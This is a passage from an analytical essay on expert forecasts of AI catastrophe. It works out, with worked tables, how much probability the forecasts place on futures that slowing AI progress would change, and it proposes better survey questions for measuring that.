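| With wording that divides both by ten | 0.2% | 1% | 5 | 0.8 points |
| With wording that adds three points to both | 5% | 13% | 2.6 | 8 points |
| If respondents had not exaggerated the contrast | 4% | 8% | 2 | 4 points |

The change in the college graduates' answers looks much more like division by some factor than subtraction of a fixed number of points, since an answer of 2% can't fall by more than two points. If LEAP's experts are similar, "five times as likely" is a more reliable finding than "eight points more likely". But the time-sensitive band is measured in points, so someone who accepts the fivefold ratio but doubts the 10% has no firm estimate of how many catastrophes a slower pace would prevent.

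Asking about two scenarios can also create an error that a single question would not. A respondent who sees "slow progress" next to "rapid progress" may assume the survey team expects different answers, and exaggerate the difference to show they noticed the contrast. Checking these answers against the respondent's forecast with no scenario attached would not necessarily reveal the exaggeration. If the respondent thinks slow and rapid progress are equally likely, answers of 4% and 8% imply an overall forecast of 6%, and so do answers of 2% and 10%.

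A survey team could test for exaggeration by showing each respondent only one of the scenarios, chosen at random, and comparing the two groups. This would require more respondents, because people disagree so much about risk that most of the pessimists in a small sample might end up in one group. Giving half of each group the odds format would also show whether wording changes the ratio, the difference or both.

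### Predicting AI is a different skill from predicting what delay would do

Anyone can check forecasts of benchmark scores against new results every few months, but there is no comparable way to check a belief that an extra two years would lower the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points.

Someone who is good at predicting AI benchmark scores is not necessarily good at predicting whether slower progress reduces catastrophic risk. Dana and Ed, the hypothetical experts who disagreed about whether slow progress prevents catastrophes or merely postpones them, could both predict every benchmark score for the next decade exactly and still disagree. They differ on how quickly safety research works, whether institutions use the time they get, and how rivals behave in the meantime.

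A few forecasts come closer to those questions, with mixed results. The typical Epoch AI forecaster overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, when the figure was about 0.6%. That matters for anyone who counts on public alarm to make governments act. The typical forecaster also underestimated the danger, giving only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' potential to help create biological and similar weapons from "medium" to "high" during 2025, which it did.

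Two cases are far too few to establish a pattern, but forecasters could build a longer record from similar events. When a company postpones a model to test it further, for instance, they could predict how many serious flaws the extra weeks will uncover and whether the company will fix them before release. The results would help test the belief that developers who get more time use it to make AI safer, which forecasts about a longer slowdown depend on. Even accurate predictions would not prove that anyone can foresee how a ten-year slowdown would affect human survival.

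## How much probability the answers place on futures that delay would change

None of these studies includes a direct estimate of the probability that a catastrophe would happen at a faster pace of AI progress but not at a slower one, though their forecasts do limit what it could be. If delay caused the whole difference between each pair of forecasts, such futures would account for 8 to 10 percentage points of probability in the LEAP experts' median forecasts and 68 to 75 points in Greenblatt's estimates.

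### From two forecasts to a range

The probabilities of the four kinds of future add up to 100%, and each can be given a letter:

| | Safe at the slower pace | Catastrophe at the slower pace |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe at the faster pace** | *a* | *d* (harmed by delay) |
| **Catastrophe at the faster pace** | *h* (the time-sensitive band) | *c* |

Let *F* be the risk of catastrophe at the faster pace and *S* the risk at the slower pace. Adding up the cases that end in catastrophe gives

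*F = h + c* and *S = d + c.*

The futures in *c* end badly at either pace, so they cancel out when one subtracts *S* from *F*:

*F − S = h − d.*

A pair of forecasts therefore gives only the net effect of delay. For example, someone who puts the risk at 26% at the faster pace and 16% at the slower pace could hold any of these views:

| Time-sensitive band | Harmed by delay | Catastrophe at either pace | Safe at either pace |
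|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 16% | 74% |
| 14% | 4% | 12% | 70% |
| 26% | 16% | 0% | 58% |

The two forecasts still set a minimum for the band. Since *h = F − c*, the band is smallest when *c* is largest. But *c* can't be larger than either *F* or *S*, so the band is at least *F − S*, or zero if *S* is larger.

The band is largest when *c* is as small as possible. Usually *c* could be zero, and then the band equals *F*. But if *F* and *S* add up to more than 100%, some futures must end in catastrophe at both paces, and *c* is at least *F + S − 1*. The band is then at most *1 − S*. Putting the limits together,

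*larger of 0 and F − S ≤ h ≤ smaller of F and 1 − S.*

The band's probability has an upper limit because every future in it ends in catastrophe at the faster pace and is safe at the slower one. That probability therefore can't exceed either *F*, the probability of catastrophe at the faster pace, or *1 − S*, the probability of safety at the slower pace.

Better forecasting would not remove the ambiguity, which also arises in medical trials. If 26% of patients die without a drug and 16% die with it, the drug may have saved 10 patients in every 100 and harmed nobody, or saved 26 and killed 16 who would have lived. Researchers can't tell from the trial which happened because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it.

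The net effect is enough for a single decision between the two paces, because it shows which has the lower risk. The size of the band matters if people could find out which kind of future they are in. They could then slow down only where it helps, and catastrophe would happen only in the futures that end badly at either pace. In the top row of the table, slowing down never does harm, so this knowledge would leave the risk at 16%. It would cut the risk to 12% in the middle row and to zero in the bottom row.

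### The range for each set of forecasts

The table below applies these limits to four sets of forecasts, treating each pair as if it described the effect of delay alone. That assumption is doubtful in every case, because LEAP's scenarios and the AGI arrival dates also imply other things about the world, and Greenblatt's plans differ in effort and cooperation as well as time.

The sources also define catastrophe differently. In LEAP, it means AI directly killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. In Eli Lifland's 2022 forecasts, it means an existential catastrophe; for Greenblatt, an AI takeover; and for Metaculus, apparently the death of more than 95% of humanity.

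| Forecasts | Faster pace | Slower pace | Time-sensitive band | Band's minimum share of total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts (rapid or slow progress) | 10% | 2% | 8 to 10 points | 80% |
| Lifland (AGI in 2025–2029 or 2040–2059) | 60% | 50% | 10 to 50 points | 17% |
| Greenblatt (Plan E or Plan A) | 75% | 7% | 68 to 75 points | 91% |
| Metaculus (AGI in 2025–2029 or 2040–2059) | 50% | 16% | 34 to 50 points | 68% |

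The last column divides the smallest possible band by the risk at the faster pace. For LEAP's experts, that is 8 ÷ 10, or 80%.

Greenblatt places the most probability on futures that delay would change, and those futures also make up the largest share of his total risk. LEAP's experts put the total risk at only 10%, but four-fifths of it depends on pace, so they rank last by probability and second by share. Lifland puts the total at 60%, and his forecasts imply that at least a sixth of that depends on when AGI arrives. His minimum is therefore 10 percentage points, slightly more than the LEAP experts' 8.

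Someone deciding whether a slowdown is worthwhile needs the figure in percentage points, because it measures how much the slowdown would change the probability of catastrophe. The share is better for comparing people who disagree about how dangerous AI is overall, and it stays the same when a question's wording raises or lowers both forecasts by the same proportion.

The Metaculus row depends on whether its 50% is a real forecast or just the position of an untouched slider. Using the 28% for AGI in the 2030s instead gives a much smaller band, 12 to 28 points, and a minimum share of 43%, although the comparison also covers a shorter delay.

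The LEAP result also depends on which faster pace is compared with slow progress. The median expert put the risk by 2100 at 5% when the question assumed no particular pace. Comparing that with the 2% for slow progress gives a band of only 3 to 5 points.

### How much of Greenblatt's band is due to time

Greenblatt's estimates imply by far the largest band, but his two plans differ in more than the extra time they allow. Estimates from one *AI 2040* author help separate the effect of time from the other differences. He gives an 80% chance of missing a great future without a slowdown, 50% with a crude ten-year cap on everyone's computing power, and 5% if the world carries out the full plan well. Compared with no slowdown, the crude cap gives a band of 30 to 50 points and the full plan gives one of 75 to 80. These numbers are not comparable with Greenblatt's, because a future can fall short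 of great without an AI catastrophe, but they suggest that a band like his would be much smaller if nobody used the extra time well.

Lifland's own estimates show a similar contrast. His 2022 forecasts by arrival date require a band of only 10 points. In 2026 he put the risk of takeover at 75% in a race and 28% under a verified international slowdown, which gives a band of 47 to 72 points. His views may have changed, but the newer comparison also includes far more safety work and places the extra time just before AI becomes dangerous.

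### Where in the range the answer probably lies

The ranges for LEAP and Greenblatt are narrow because their risk estimates for the slower pace are low. Any future harmed by delay ends in catastrophe at the slower pace, so if the risk at that pace is 2%, delay can harm at most 2 futures in 100. Lifland's estimate for the slower pace is 50%, so delay could harm many more.

Lifland's reasoning rules out part of that range. A band of 50 points would mean that every future that is safe with early AGI ends in catastrophe with late AGI. But he gives 10% to futures in which alignment is fairly easy and common-sense precautions are enough. If those futures stay safe at either pace, the band is at most 40 points, and delay harms at most 30 points.

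Even 40 points is hard to reconcile with the rest of his explanation. He thought extra time would probably help technical research and guessed that it would help coordination slightly. A band of 40 would mean that delay ruins three-quarters of the futures in which early AGI would have gone well. A band much closer to 10 fits better, though probably not exactly 10, because he also mentioned ways a later arrival could hurt.

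More generally, if the outcome depends mainly on something that pace doesn't change, such as how hard alignment is, the same futures will tend to go badly at both paces, and the band will be near its minimum. It will be near its maximum only if slowing down replaces one set of dangers with another, for example by preventing accidents but causing wars.

Luck alone can produce a band. Suppose a forecaster thinks catastrophe has a 50% chance at either pace. If history ran once at each pace, with the outcomes determined independently, a quarter of futures would end in catastrophe only at the faster pace and another quarter only at the slower one. The band would be 25 points, even though neither pace is safer than the other.

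It makes more sense for the band to include only futures in which delay changes the outcome for a reason, such as researchers finding a flaw they would otherwise have missed. A band that also includes changes due to luck isn't much use, because people can't learn in advance which futures will turn out better by luck.

### Disagreement between people does not measure the band

Experts can disagree about how dangerous AI is even if none of them thinks the pace of progress matters, so their disagreement alone doesn't show that slowing down could change the outcome. The three invented groups below all give an average risk of 50% at the faster pace.

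| Group | Risk at the faster pace | Risk at the slower pace | Band each member sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half are certain of safety and half are certain of catastrophe | 0% or 100% | 0% or 100% | None |
| Everyone thinks the outcome depends only on whether alignment is solvable, and gives that even odds | 50% | 50% | None |
| Everyone thinks a catastrophe is as likely as not, and that slowing down would certainly prevent it | 50% | 0% | 50 points |

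In the split group, some members are certain of safety and the rest are certain of catastrophe, and nobody expects a slower pace to change the outcome. Members of the other group all give alignment even odds, but they are uncertain about something that is already settled, so waiting won't change it.

People with extreme risk estimates can place only a little probability on futures in which delay would prevent a catastrophe. Someone who sees a 1% risk at the faster pace can give those futures at most 1 percentage point, and the same limit applies to someone who sees a 99% risk even at the slower pace. People with middling estimates can give those futures much more probability, but they don't have to.

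Averaging people's forecasts hides these individual limits. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises a 2023 project that brought sceptics and worried researchers together. The final median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the worried researchers. The average of the two is about 10%, which would allow a band of up to 10 points, but the band could be at most 0.12 points for a typical sceptic and 20 points for a typical worried researcher.

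In Lifland's 2022 forum thread, 37 people (excluding two apparent duplicates) used votes to forecast the risk both for AGI in the late 2020s and for AGI between 2040 and 2059. Their average forecasts were 64% and 40%, so the band could be anywhere from 24 to 60 points. Calculating each person's range first and then averaging gives 25 to 41 points. The upper limit is about a third lower because many participants' risk estimates were too high or too low to allow a large band, which the average forecasts hide.

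### Variation within and between forecasters

Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the variation in the LEAP experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts.

They used questions that asked for a range. For example, experts estimated what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, giving a central forecast, a low one (with a 25% chance that the true figure would be lower) and a high one (with a 25% chance that it would be higher). The researchers fitted a probability curve to each person's three numbers, combined the curves and split the total:

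*total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of people's average forecasts.*

On that question, the typical expert's own range was 9% to 28% of work hours. The experts' central forecasts were spread about as widely, with a quarter at 9% or below and a quarter at 30% or above. Individual uncertainty accounted for 53% of the variation. It accounted for 41% on a question about sales of AI-discovered drugs in 2027, and for 37% of the variation in the general public's forecasts across all questions.

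On these questions, a typical expert's own uncertainty is roughly as large as the disagreement among experts, so the experts are not rival camps whose members are all confident. The exact split between uncertainty and disagreement depends on the shape of the curves that the researchers fitted, especially at the extremes.

The questions behind this finding were about quantities such as work hours and test scores, so it does not apply to catastrophe, which either happens or doesn't. For an event like that, the same formula can attribute about half the variation to individual uncertainty even when the group is sharply divided. If half of a group put the risk at 14% and the other half at 86%, individual uncertainty would account for 48% of the variation and disagreement for 52%, although nobody's estimate is near 50%.

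The formula is even less informative at low probabilities. The typical sceptic in the 2023 project put the risk at 0.12%, and the typical worried researcher put it at 20%. In a group split evenly between those two answers, individual uncertainty would account for 89% of the variation, even though half of the group would be almost certain that no catastrophe was coming.

The finding is also not about the pace of AI progress. An expert can be very unsure how many work hours AI will assist, and equally unsure whether it will cause a catastrophe, without thinking that delay would change either outcome.

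### Why subtracting medians can mislead

The 8-point gap in LEAP's forecasts is the difference between two medians, and it may not be the difference that any expert had in mind. Three invented forecasters show how this can happen:

| | Rapid progress | Slow progress | Own difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 10% | 9% | 1 point |
| Ivan | 3% | 2% | 1 point |
| Jo | 40% | 1% | 39 points |
| **Median** | **10%** | **2%** | **1 point** |

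The medians of 10% and 2% match those of the LEAP experts. They are 8 points apart, but the median of the respondents' individual differences is 1 point, and nobody's difference is close to 8. Hana is the median respondent for rapid progress and Ivan for slow progress, so subtracting the medians compares Hana's view of one scenario with Ivan's view of the other.

Averages don't have this problem. The three forecasters' average risk is 17.7% under rapid progress and 4% under slow progress, and the 13.7-point difference equals the average of their individual differences. But most of that average difference comes from Jo.

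The error is noticeable in the votes in Lifland's thread. Among the 37 people who forecast both periods, the median risk fell 29 points, from 74% to 45%, but the median change in individual forecasts was a drop of only 23 points. Individual changes also varied widely. More than a quarter of participants either raised their forecast or lowered it by 8 points or less, and more than a quarter lowered it by at least 40 points.

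LEAP's figures could be too high or too low. The Forecasting Research Institute has already divided each respondent's forecast of an AI catastrophe by their forecast of a catastrophe from any cause, then taken the median. Doing the same with each respondent's forecasts for rapid and slow progress would show how much difference a typical expert expects pace to make, and would not require a new survey.

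### Asking about the band directly

Even complete individual forecasts would leave a range for the probability each person places on futures that delay would change. To measure that probability, a survey would have to ask people about both paces of AI progress at once and have them say which futures change and in which direction.

It would also have to describe the delay as something people do on purpose, so that respondents don't infer that the technology turned out to be hard. It should say how long the delay lasts and what happens to safety research in the meantime. To avoid counting postponed catastrophes as prevented ones, the deadline should run from the arrival of advanced AI instead of falling in a fixed year. A question along these lines might read:

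> Suppose the leading AI powers agree in 2028 to delay AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do, by five years. The agreement might hold or break down. Yearly spending on AI safety research is the same with or without it.
>
> Imagine 100 futures that reflect your uncertainty about how hard AI is to make safe and how people will behave. Each future happens twice, once with the agreement and once without it. The technology is equally hard to make safe both times, and events of pure luck turn out the same way unless the agreement gives them a reason to change.
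>
> A catastrophe means that, within 50 years of AGI's arrival, AI kills more than 10% of humanity or permanently takes control of the world. How many of the 100 futures belong in each group? You may use decimals, and your answers should add up to 100.
>
> A. No catastrophe, with or without the agreement
>
> B. A catastrophe without the agreement, but not with it
>
> C. A catastrophe with the agreement, but not without it
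>
> D. A catastrophe with or without the agreement

The answer to B is the time-sensitive band, and the answer to C is the probability of futures harmed by delay. B plus D gives the person's risk without the agreement, and C plus D gives the risk with it. The survey team could also ask for those two risks directly, on another page, to check for consistency. Someone who answers 10% without the agreement and 2% with it but puts 5 futures in B has contradicted themselves, because B must be at least 8 for the risk to fall by 8 points.

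Decimals matter because many superforecasters put the risk well below 1%, and whole numbers would force them to choose between zero and an answer several times too high. Listing C separately should also remind people that delay can do harm, though some might put a future there just because the option exists. Giving half of the respondents the two simple risk questions first, and the other half the four groups first, would show whether the format changes the answers.

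A survey with little space could add one question to an ordinary risk forecast: "Of the catastrophes you expect without a delay, what percentage would the delay prevent?" Multiplying the two answers gives the band. If someone puts the risk at 10% and thinks the delay would prevent 40% of those catastrophes, the band is 4 percentage points. The question leaves out futures that delay would make worse, so it can't show whether delay reduces the risk overall.

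A survey team should publish the anonymised individual answers along with the averages, whichever version it used. The medians for the four groups might not add up to 100, and a median band of 5 points could come from a panel that mostly agrees on 5 or from one divided between answers of zero and 30.
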